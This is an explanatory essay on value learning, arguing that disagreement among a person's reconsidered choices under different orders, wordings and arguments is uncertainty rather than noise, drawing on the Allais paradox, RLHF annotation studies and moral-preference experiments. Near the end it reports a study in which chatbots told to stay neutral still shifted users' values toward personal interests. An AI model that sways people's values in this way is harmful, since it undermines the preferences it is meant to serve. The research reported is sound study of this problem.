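# Treating the procedure-sensitivity of reflective choices as uncertainty in value learning

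## What is being proposed, and what problem does it answer?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person wants from their choices, ratings or answers, so that an AI system can act on it. The system that makes the inference, called the learner, usually has to treat a choice as evidence of a preference that existed before anyone asked. But the order of the options, the wording of the problem and the arguments a person hears beforehand can all change the choice even when the options stay the same, and thinking the matter over does not reliably remove the effect. One proposal is that a learner should present the same choice to a person in several ways, let the person reconsider each time, and treat disagreement among the results as uncertainty about what the person prefers. Learners more commonly average this disagreement out as noise.

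### Two choices that conflict

Two problems devised by the French economist Maurice Allais in the early 1950s show how a careful person can make conflicting choices. In the first, the options are $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they are an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people choose the certain $1 million in the first problem and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. Even a 1% risk of getting nothing looks bad when $1 million is guaranteed, but when the odds are 11% and 10%, it seems sensible to choose the larger prize.

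The conflict shows up if the gambles become a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, of which the person draws one.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First problem, risky option | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second problem, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second problem, risky option | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

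Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either option, $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. Under the sure-thing principle, outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them, so these tickets can be ignored. The remaining choice is the same in both problems, $1 million on eleven tickets or $5 million on ten and nothing on one. A person who prefers the $1 million option in one problem should therefore prefer it in the other.

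The principle is the counterpart of the independence axiom in expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In that theory a person attaches a value, or utility, to each outcome, weights it by its probability, and picks the option with the largest total. Write U for utility, with prizes in millions of dollars. Taking the certain million means that

U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.89 U(1) + 0.01 U(0),

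and subtracting the shared 0.89 U(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0). Taking the risky option in the second problem means that

0.10 U(5) + 0.90 U(0) > 0.11 U(1) + 0.89 U(0),

and subtracting the shared 0.89 U(0) leaves exactly the opposite inequality. Caution cannot explain this. A cautious person can take the safe option twice and a bold one the risky option twice, but no set of utilities fits the mixed pair, which goes by the name of the Allais pattern.

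In May 1952 Allais tried the two problems on the American statistician Leonard Savage over lunch at a Paris symposium, where Savage was presenting his own axioms of rational choice. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) recounts that Savage's answers broke the axiom he defended by appeal to the sure-thing principle. Savage described what happened next in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), using prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. He laid the gambles out as lottery tickets, set aside tickets 12 to 100, and asked himself whether he would give up an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2.5 million. He decided he would not, so he kept his first choice, reversed his second, and concluded that he had "corrected an error", although the original pair still attracted him. He compared himself to a man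 buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the extra seems trifling beside the price of the car, until he reflects that he would never spend that sum on a radio for a car he already owned.

A learner that had watched Savage would now have two answers from him to the second problem, though only his way of looking at the gambles had changed. The later answer has the better claim to be what he wanted, since he had thought about it and stood by it, but it came from one particular way of thinking. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, ask why he reversed the second choice and not the first, given that the principle requires only that the two agree. Savage's answer was that, once he had reduced both problems to the same smaller question, his taste favoured the sure gift. Yet he had posed that question with a guaranteed sum on one side, and certainty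 was what had made the safe option attractive. Had he posed it as eleven tickets in a hundred against ten, he might well have gone the other way. Savage also allowed that someone who still holds the conflicting pair after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle.

### Why a learner would want reconsidered choices

Most value learning in current use relies on people's first answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method for fitting language models to human preferences, paid annotators compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer people will favour, and developers train the original model to score well on those predictions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method assumes that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it,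 and that pooling the answers recovers the true signal where annotators disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt the first two assumptions for questions about values, where people often make up an opinion on the spot or answer without having one. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators in an analysis of existing feedback data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of annotators can be expected to change some verdicts, but purely random errors would tend to cancel out in a majority, and they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions.

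The wording of a question also affects people's answers, even when nobody is trying to mislead. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment on two theories of how people compare stretches of behaviour: by the total reward collected, or by how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When only the question was changed, to favour one theory or the other, a learner using the favoured theory reached near-optimal behaviour from the resulting data more often than from data gathered with a neutral question. This is useful to an engineer who already knows the right answer, but when a learner is trying to discover what someone wants, it gives whoever writes the question some influence over the answer.

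Reconsidering is the obvious remedy for a hasty or ill-informed answer. If a person reaches for a glass of bleach believing it is water, a system that learned only from that choice would hand over the bleach. *Normative extrapolated volition*, an essay on what it means to say that someone would want something on reflection, gives a milder example in which a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator contains only lemonade, and the sensible thing is to bring the lemonade. Facts settle cases like these. The essay also describes a person who wants revenge on a rival family but could be dissuaded by a long talk about the effects of revenge on civilisation. This person needs to hear arguments, which somebody has to present in some order and in some words. So a learner that moves from first answers to reflective choices (choices a person makes after reconsidering) removes one source of error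 but introduces another, because those choices may depend on how the arguments are presented.

### Vary, compare, widen

The proposal deals with the second source of error in three steps. The learner first varies the procedure, which means anything about how the question is asked that can change while the options stay the same, such as order, wording, the balance of the arguments, and who presents them. It then compares the reflective choices that each procedure produces. Finally, it adjusts its estimate of the preference: it can be more confident where the choices agree, but where they disagree it widens the estimate to cover the different answers instead of settling on a point between them.

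An invented example shows how this departs from averaging. Maria and Ben each face the second Allais problem twenty times, after hearing one argument for the safe option and one for the risky option. On ten occasions the argument for safety comes first, on the other ten the argument for risk. (Suppose that they answer afresh each time, which real people would not.)

| Times the person takes the safe option | Safe argument first | Risky argument first | All occasions |
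|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Ben | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

A learner that averages will record a 50% chance of choosing safety for both Ben and Maria, and will probably read it as indifference. That is a fair description of Ben, who wavers whatever the order of the arguments. But Maria has a firm view after hearing the arguments in one order and the opposite firm view after hearing them in the other, so she was never indifferent.

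More data makes the mistake worse. If the learner treats the pooled answers as tosses of a single coin, its margin of error (one standard error) falls from about 11 percentage points after twenty answers to about 1 point after two thousand, so it grows more certain that Maria does not care which option she gets. Under the proposal, extra repetitions would only confirm that the two procedures yield about 90% and 10%, and the gap between them would stay in the estimate as doubt about her preference. This doubt is procedure uncertainty, as distinct from the noise in Ben's answers. If Maria really is indifferent, the learner may pick for her at random or let a trivial advantage decide. But if she has a strong preference and the learner has not identified which option she prefers, picking at random creates a serious risk of giving her the wrong one when the outcome matters to her.

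Averaging Maria's answers is right if she has a settled preference and the argument she hears first pushes her away from it by the same amount in either order, but in opposite directions, so that the two pushes cancel. The twenty answers cannot confirm this assumption about how order affects her, because they would look the same if one of the two hearings had been sound and the other misleading.

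*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences, pools answers across orders. It asks a model which of two states of the world it would prefer, asks again with the order swapped, and adds up the counts. The stated reason is that judgements vary with framing. The resulting probability reflects some of this variation, but a model that always picked the first option would score 50%, the same as a model that was undecided. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that percentages are similarly ambiguous for people. An annotator who prefers one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from, or may be responding to the wording or the order. When the researchers suspect that the way of eliciting preferences is at fault, they suggest repairing it or screening the annotators. The proposal instead keeps the conflicting answers and lets them lower the learner's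 confidence.

Much depends on which procedures the learner admits. Enough tricks of wording can change almost any choice, and a learner that took every such change as evidence of uncertainty would never conclude that anyone wanted anything. *Normative extrapolated volition* faces the same difficulty and rules out arguments that amount to hacking a person's brain. Savage's two views of the second problem are a harder case, since neither involves a trick.

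### Where the parts come from

The idea seems to have no founding paper, and its parts have separate histories. The oldest part comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at. Yudkowsky's answer was, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would have to work this out by extrapolating from a model of each person's mind, and he named several ways the extrapolation could go badly. "Spread" occurs when the extrapolated wish becomes unpredictable, intractable or random, as when a person has only a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when the person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain indignantly if they didn't. He called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them.

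Maria's case is closest to spread, because her conclusion depends on the path that leads to it. The Allais pattern, in someone who also accepts the sure-thing principle, is closer to muddle. The match is only approximate, because spread as Yudkowsky defined it includes chance and would therefore cover Ben as well as Maria, whereas the proposal needs to distinguish them. His recommendations for the AI carry over more directly. Where spread is significant, the AI should leave options open. Where spread and muddle together grow too great, a young AI "does not guess" but leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself or shuts down.

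*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a 2012 post by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who signs as crazy88, responds to the philosophical objection that a person has many possible idealised selves, which may give conflicting advice. It suggests running the person's reflection along several routes by simulating versions of them "along different developmental paths" and placing some of these in a parliament, where they vote and trade until a single view emerges. The post offers this as a way of finding out what someone values, not as a definition of it. The proposal discussed here needs the same distinction, because a learner can be uncertain about a person's values only if the vote does not itself determine them. A close vote and a unanimous one can lead to the same decision, so a learner following the proposal would also record how the votes were divided.

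The claim that contradictory answers carry information comes from *One-step hypothetical preferences*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. He uses "hypothetical" to mean a brief event, such as a friend's question or an email, that would lead a person to imagine a situation and judge one state of affairs better than another. A one-step hypothetical raises an issue new to the person, such as an unfamiliar thought experiment or whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up today. Armstrong wanted an AI to estimate how a person would respond across the whole range of such events, since nobody could try them all. He expected the responses to contradict one another depending on phrasing and timing, more than answers to everyday questions do. A reader asked whether such questions uncover hidden preferences or merely force people to choose. Armstrong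 replied that they do a bit of both, and that the pattern by which different questions lead to contradictory answers is "relevant, and not random". He stated this as an expectation and gave no data for it.

Armstrong also wanted each intervention to be short, and the first of its kind within perhaps a week, so that the AI would record the person's values and have little chance to change them. A learner that seeks reflective choices gives up some of that protection because it has to let people hear arguments, sometimes at length. An argument that helps one person recognize what they already wanted may persuade another to want something new.

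## How far do arguments move people's considered choices about risk?

Savage changed one of his two choices after reasoning about them. Starting in the late 1960s, a few researchers tested whether other people would also change their choices after hearing arguments for or against the sure-thing principle. Their results conflicted, partly because they presented the arguments in different ways.

### Interviews, written arguments and group discussion

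MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, tested the basic assumptions of decision theory on 38 business people. Mongin (2019), in a history of the Allais problems, describes the test of the sure-thing principle. Subjects first chose in a pair of problems like Allais's, worded as financial decisions. They then read two answers, supposedly from earlier subjects. One answer was to take the risky option in both problems, justified by a version of the principle. The other was to follow the Allais pattern, justified by the appeal of certainty. Subjects wrote down which answer they preferred and why. MacCrimmon repeated the exercise twice with small changes, then interviewed the subjects face to face.

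During the interviews people moved towards the principle, which suggested that their violations had been mistakes. But the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky objected to the procedure because an interviewer who means only to explain a principle can easily seem to be recommending it. Mongin adds that MacCrimmon never reported how many subjects ended up with choices that matched the reasons they accepted. Also, the only written answer that obeyed the principle was to take the risky option twice. Savage had obeyed it by taking the safe option twice, so anyone drawn to his solution had to think of it unaided.

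Slovic and Tversky (1974) replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Their 29 subjects chose, read one argument, and chose again. Those who had obeyed the principle read an Allais-style argument for breaking it, and those who had broken it read a Savage-style argument for obeying it. In the second round, 17 of the 29 (59%) chose the Allais pattern. With so few subjects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 75%. No real money was at stake. Slovic and Tversky also stated the gambles as bare probabilities, which Mongin thinks may have favoured the Allais pattern. MacCrimmon had tied each prize to a particular event, making it easier to see which outcomes the two options share.

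They then ran a second experiment with 39 new subjects, using the same problems and arguments. Subjects read and scored both arguments before making any choice. They tended to score Allais's argument higher, but then chose clearly in line with expected utility theory. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile this with their first result and drew no conclusion from the study as a whole. The experiments differed in whether subjects saw one argument or two, whether they scored them, and whether they had already made a choice they might defend, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Still, the change of procedure seems to have affected people's choices more than the arguments had.

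Five years later, MacCrimmon and Larsson again found a mismatch between the arguments people approve and the choices they make. They asked 19 subjects to make a long series of choices and then to rate general rules for choosing from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). In problems of Allais's type, ten of the 19 chose exactly as expected utility theory requires, but on average those ten rated its rules lower than a rule that favours certainty. A learner would have been wrong about these people if it had inferred their choices from the principle they accepted, or the principle from their choices.

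In Moskowitz (1974), subjects chose, read arguments, discussed them in groups, and chose again. Moskowitz also presented the problems in several forms, including tables and tree diagrams, to make the principle as clear as he could. Subjects moved towards the principle, but a sizeable share kept to the Allais pattern. What each person hears in a free discussion depends on who else is in the room and who speaks first, so the result is hard to attribute to any particular argument.

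Slovic and Tversky watched which way people moved because, if a principle really applies to a problem, people who understand it better should be readier to accept it. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, call this the understanding/acceptance assumption. On this view, violations that disappear after a good explanation were misunderstandings, and violations that survive one count against the principle. Stanovich and West judge that the 1974 results gave the sure-thing principle little support. But the assumption favours one side only when better understanding moves people in one direction. If Savage's and Allais's arguments each persuade people who had sided with the other, it favours neither, and 29 people were too few to show whether that was happening.

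### One argument each for 147 people

Almost half a century later, researchers at the University of Osnabrück in Germany repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 subjects and real prizes. They showed each gamble as a strip of a hundred lottery tickets. In both test problems, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same under either option, so according to the principle people should ignore them. The two test problems were mixed in with 28 others. Afterwards the software showed each person the test problems again, with their earlier answers and a single argument, against those answers, and asked them to choose again. People who had broken the principle read Savage's argument for obeying it. People who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for preferring safety in the first problem and risk in the second.

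| | Obeyed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed it at first, read Allais's argument | 54 | 33 | 87 |
| Broke it at first, read Savage's argument | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 61 | 147 |

After the arguments, 65 people, or 44% of the sample, had changed sides. The number obeying the principle only fell from 87 to 86 because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

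The violations also shifted toward the Allais pattern. At first they split fairly evenly between that pattern and its reverse, which is choosing the risky option in the first problem and the safe one in the second. Afterwards 50 people showed the Allais pattern and only 11 the reverse. Of the 33 people who stopped obeying the principle, 31 moved to the Allais pattern, in line with the argument they had read. Of the 32 who started obeying it, 16 had first shown the reverse pattern, for which the researchers knew of no argument. They point out that this outcome is unsurprising if both arguments have some force, since nobody was arguing for the reverse pattern.

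They also concluded that Allais's argument was the more persuasive, because 31 people switched from obeying the principle to the Allais pattern and only 16 switched the other way, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.029). But this comparison ignores how many people read each argument. Allais's argument persuaded 31 of its 87 readers, or 36%. The published counts imply that between 33 and 42 people began with the Allais pattern, so Savage's argument persuaded between 38% and 48% of them. Savage's argument was therefore at least as persuasive per reader. The experiment does show that each argument can persuade a substantial minority of the people who start on the other side.

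### What either argument would have done alone

The Osnabrück design balanced the arguments across the group, though not for any one person. Its results can be used to estimate what would have happened if everyone had seen only one side's argument. If the researchers had shown only Savage's argument, the 87 people who already obeyed the principle would have had no reason to change, and 32 of the other 60 would have joined them. If they had shown only Allais's argument, 33 of the 87 would have stopped obeying the principle and nobody would have started.

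| Argument shown | People obeying the principle | Share of 147 |
|---|---|---|
| None (first choices) | 87 | 59% |
| Savage's only | 87 + 32 = 119 | 81% |
| Allais's only | 87 − 33 = 54 | 37% |
| To each person, the one against their first choice (what happened) | 54 + 32 = 86 | 59% |

A learner that took reconsidered choices at face value would therefore have inferred that either four in five people or fewer than two in five accept the sure-thing principle, depending on which argument it had shown them. In both cases, people would have thought again before answering.

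The estimate assumes that people who read no argument against their first choice would have kept to it, and that the argument caused every switch. Both assumptions are wrong to the extent that people change their answers merely because someone asks them again. The gap between 119 and 54 is 65 people, the number who switched, so each person who would have switched without reading an argument reduces the gap by one.

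The Osnabrück researchers had no comparison group that chose twice without seeing arguments, so the number of such people has to come from another study. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 decisions five times, with no arguments or feedback. Two of the decisions tested independence, the counterpart of the sure-thing principle. In one, both gambles had a 25% chance of paying nothing. The other offered the same two gambles with every chance of winning cut in half, which should not affect which one a person prefers. In the first round, 98 people (32%) violated independence. In the last round, 76 (25%) did, a fall just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.060).

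If the 60 people who broke the principle at Osnabrück had become more consistent at the same rate, about 13 of them would have come to obey it without reading any argument. That raises the estimated number who would obey it after hearing only Allais's argument from 54 to 67, or 46%, and narrows the gap from 44 percentage points to 35. This allowance is generous because the Osnabrück subjects chose only twice. By the second round of Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, the number of violators had fallen by 14 rather than 22, which would be equivalent to about nine people at Osnabrück.

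In another respect the allowance may be too small. The fall from 98 to 76 is a net figure, and it could hide many more people switching in both directions. All of those switches should be subtracted from the gap. The Osnabrück results roughly indicate how many there were. Someone who obeys the principle and then changes one answer at random is as likely to give the reverse pattern as the Allais pattern. Only two of the 87 gave the reverse pattern, which suggests that about four switched at random. If four people would have stopped obeying the principle anyway, a net gain of 13 requires that 17 others would have started. Then 21 of the 65 switches would have happened without the arguments, and the remaining 44 leave a gap of 30 percentage points.

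This figure is rough. People who had just read Allais's argument would have steered away from the reverse pattern, so two probably undercounts the stray changes in that direction. Dohmen and Gerasimou's test also differs from Allais's. It has no certain prize, and the two gambles in each pair pay the same on average, so it lacks the certainty that makes the Allais pattern attractive. Their subjects could also put off a decision for a small fee. They did so 192 times at the pair with the awkward halved probabilities and 59 times at the corresponding pair. Putting off one decision and making the other counted as a violation, so some violations were refusals to choose rather than contradictory choices.

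Even so, the comparison makes it hard to attribute most of the Osnabrück switching to practice. Independence was one of the rules on which repetition helped least. By contrast, the share of people who broke transitivity (the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) fell from 25% to 12% over the same five rounds. The people who became fully consistent had scored higher on reasoning tests than the rest. Practice seems to correct slips more than it corrects violations that people can defend.

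### Did people switch to please the experimenter?

The switching could also be what psychologists call a demand effect, since subjects in experiments often try to work out what the researcher wants and then supply it. The Osnabrück subjects had reason to suspect that the researchers wanted a particular response, because they read the argument on screen as some economists' interpretation of their behaviour and were then asked to make the same two choices again. They also read that they were under no obligation to follow the economists and that there were no right or wrong answers, which may have reassured some of them.

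The payment was meant to give subjects a reason to choose what they really preferred. They earned €13.05 on average, of which €5 was for turning up and the rest came from one choice that the computer picked at random from the 32 they had made. This incentive was weak because each repeated choice had only a 1 in 32 chance of counting, so subjects who wanted to be agreeable could expect to lose very little money by it.

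The researchers also replied that if subjects had simply been doing as they were told, both arguments should have been equally persuasive. Instead, people who read Savage's argument switched to the position it recommended 53% of the time, and people who read Allais's did so 36% of the time, a difference too large to attribute easily to chance (p = 0.033). Deference therefore can't explain all of the switching, but it could explain much of it. If 30% of people would go along with any argument an economist showed them, the two rates could still be 53% and 36%, and most of the movement towards Allais would be deference.

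The stronger reply to the objection that people switch out of deference to the experimenter comes from a doctoral thesis completed at Osnabrück in 2022. It compared people who read only the argument against their first choice with people who read both arguments. Someone who reads both cannot tell which one the experimenter favours, so if deference caused the switching, that group should have switched less. But whether people switched did not depend on whether they had read one argument or two. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a difference the comparison could have detected.

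Taken at face value, the thesis also complicates the idea of a balanced hearing. People who read both an argument for their first choice and one against it gave up that choice about as readily as people who read only the argument against it. Perhaps they had already thought of most of the supporting argument, while the opposing one was new to them. If so, a learner could give both sides equal space and still put more pressure on the person's first choice.

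The form of an argument may matter as well as its direction. In Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), subjects considered the principle as a general rule before facing any gambles. Those who endorsed it and then broke it were more likely to change their choices than to drop the rule. The Osnabrück subjects each read a single argument about the two problems in front of them, either for or against the principle depending on their first choices. As a group, they came no closer to obeying it.

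### Both arguments, in both orders

Mongin wanted experimenters to study reflection itself. He suggested comparing the results when people reflect alone or in company, and with or without the experimenter taking part. He only sketched this idea, but gave more detail on a simpler plan in which people choose, score general rules for choosing, and then choose again. Experimenters would give most weight to the people whose final choices agree with the rules they endorsed.

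That filter would screen out people who say they accept an argument and then ignore it, but it would not catch Maria, the invented person whose firm view reverses with the order of the arguments. She might endorse and faithfully follow a rule favouring safety if she heard the case for safety first, and a different rule if she heard the case for risk first, so she would pass the test either way.

The existing experiments also cannot show how many people are like her. The figures of 81% and 37% are group rates, and they come from different people. The 32 people who came round to the principle had started by breaking it, so they were not among the 33 who started by obeying it and then abandoned it. Nobody in the Osnabrück experiment read both arguments, so it could not show whether anyone would obey the principle after one and break it after the other. MacCrimmon's subjects and Slovic and Tversky's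 second group did see both arguments, but neither study went back to the same people with the arguments in the opposite order.

The Osnabrück researchers could have given a value learner a good deal more information by showing Savage's argument to the 33 people who had just abandoned his principle and asking them to choose again. If most had returned to the principle, their answers would have depended on which argument they had read last. If most had kept their new choice, that would have suggested that Allais's argument had persuaded them, or at least that the choice could survive an objection. A fuller test would also need people who read Savage's argument first and Allais's second, and enough time between the two for the effect of the earlier one to fade.

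## Is the variation random, or does it follow the procedure?

The Osnabrück subjects chose between gambles. AI systems mostly learn from other kinds of judgments, such as which of two answers is better or how harmful a request is, and people also change these when asked again. A learner must distinguish random changes, like Ben's, from changes that follow the procedure, like Maria's.

To tell random variation from the effect of the procedure, researchers need to know how often answers change when they repeat a question exactly and when they alter only the procedure. If more answers change with a new procedure than with an exact repeat, the procedure caused the extra changes. Few studies of people have measured both.

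### Repeating a task and redesigning it

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, took both measurements on language models, which researchers increasingly use in place of human annotators. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, three times each. The definitions stayed the same, but the designs differed in the order of the two questions, whether the model answered them together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

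The typical agreement score was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 when the design changed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before comparing designs, the researchers took each model's most common label from its three runs. This removed much of the random variation, so most of the drop must come from the designs. Someone who tested only one design would have seen only the 0.91 and concluded that the labels were stable.

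People's labels also varied between versions of the task, though less. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, collected for *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), which randomly assigned annotators to five versions of the task. The share of tweets that people labelled offensive or hateful varied between versions with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, roughly half the figure for the language models. Random assignment makes the task version the most likely cause, but different people worked on each version, so part of the spread may come from differences between the groups.

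Some changes of procedure have no visible effect on the average choice. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people comparing two answers in random order preferred the second almost exactly half the time, while all three language models given the same task favoured it. The human result rules out a strong order bias shared by most people, but individuals could still be biased, because a group split evenly between people who favour the first answer and people who favour the second would also average 50%.

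### The same kidney patients, ten times over

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, given details such as the years of life each stood to gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came back in every session, each time with the details in a new order, and the patients could swap sides of the screen. The researchers analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, leaving out those who had answered fewer than half the questions.

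On pairs designed to be easy, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, between 10% and 18% of answers differed from the one the person gave most often. That is well below the rate that guessing would produce. In the second study, where each repeated pair appeared up to 20 times, someone who tossed a coin every time would have differed from their own majority answer about 41% of the time.

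Boerstler and colleagues varied only the order of presentation, but each new order also came on a new occasion, so the 10 to 18% may not be purely an order effect. Suppose someone picks the same patient 17 times out of 20. The three exceptions might be random, or they might all come from times when that patient was on the right of the screen. The person gives the same answer 85% of the time in either case. To tell these cases apart, we would have to sort the answers by layout, and the researchers report no such analysis.

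Checking whether people favored one side would be fairly easy, because the three controversial pairs in the second study produced up to 3,120 answers. That is enough to reveal even a small preference for the left or right if most people shared it. Whether the order of the details mattered is much harder to check, because five details can appear in 120 orders and nobody saw a pair more than 20 times.

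Other findings fit both explanations. People changed their answers most when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Random wavering would produce this pattern, but so would the layout, since a small influence can change a nearly even choice. Carelessness is a less likely cause, because people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair), and when a pop-up window offered them the chance to go back, they took it less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also suggest that some people may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case switching would not be inconsistent.

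In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) raised the possibility that people's views also drift. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, again with the layout shuffled each time, and found that 6 to 20% of answers changed. They argue that this is more than random noise because people changed their answers more often when a case was difficult, when they weighed more details, and when they took longer. But purely random errors would also change more answers in close cases than in easy ones, and the associations don't predict which way a given answer will change.

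The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They found evidence of drift, because two models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some people also came to rely on fewer details, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. A learner that used one wording in the first week and another in the second could easily mistake such a change for an effect of wording. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is seldom possible to tell from choices alone which process is occurring in a particular person.

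Measuring noise requires keeping the procedure fixed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. When they had first called one answer just "slightly better", their two judgments agreed so poorly that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgments. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that weak preferences are noisy even when the question stays the same.

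### Ratings of chatbots and harmful requests

Ghafouri and colleagues place people's answers on a spectrum that runs from non-attitudes through constructed preferences to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no opinion. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Constructed preferences are those people put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Genuine preferences should survive both repetition and rewording. A separate category, measurement artifacts, covers answers from people who misread the task. In this scheme, non-attitudes should show up mainly as noise, and constructed preferences as sensitivity to wording.

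The researchers tried the scheme on PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person rated the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

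None of the 44 cases can show an effect of wording, because the wording never changed. The researchers separated the "Hello" case from the Kanye West case by judging that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, whereas a noncommittal answer might seem balanced to someone one day and evasive the next. They report as support for the scheme that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classed as non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to decide the classification. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes does not measure how common non-attitudes are in the data as a whole.

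The test of wording uses PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request would be. One researcher judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent, and the same people had rated both requests in each pair. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. This share varied widely between the pairs.

| Pair of requests | People | Shift in average rating | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
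|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 0.0 points | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 90 | 1.1 points | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 91 | 14.9 points | 24% |

The security and reactor pairs have almost the same share of large differences, but the reactor ratings moved mostly in one direction, which chance does not explain well. Even if every difference above 30 points had been the full 100, an average shift of 14.9 points among 91 people would be nearly three standard errors from zero. This looks like an effect of procedure, if the two requests were equivalent. However, one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown, and a careful reader might think one of these is more dangerous.

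The differences in the security pair nearly cancelled out. Some people may have been alarmed by one wording and some by the other, or they may have been inconsistent. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so we can't tell how many ratings would have moved by 30 points without any rewording.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, and they take this as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. However, they measure inconsistency by how widely a person's ratings vary across different requests on the same theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild requests about privacy from serious ones could therefore score as inconsistent. The comparison is also between people, so it can't show that a change of procedure makes any one person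 more lenient.

The finding that majority verdicts on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts depends on the same measure of annotator consistency. In simulated panels of five, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they included only the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine the two counts, in which case filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the verdicts on about 11% of prompts. Because the filter also selects harsher raters, the result shows only that verdicts depend on who is on the panel, which would be true even if every annotator were perfectly consistent.

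### A chatbot that takes no side

The best evidence of a procedure effect in people comes from an experiment that randomly assigned the procedure. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three dilemmas in sequence, each setting a personal interest against an obligation or attachment to others. In one, someone must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wants to live. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice for the person facing it and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

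Only the second dilemma involved AI. A quarter of the participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already given. The rest discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value, and every conversation opened with the same neutral question.

Compared with people who read the fixed text, those who had chatted shifted towards personal values, such as achievement and independence, and away from social ones. The shift was 0.51 standard deviations for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini. Half a standard deviation would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences had almost vanished, mostly because the chat groups moved back and partly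 because the fixed-text group had been moving gradually towards personal values throughout.

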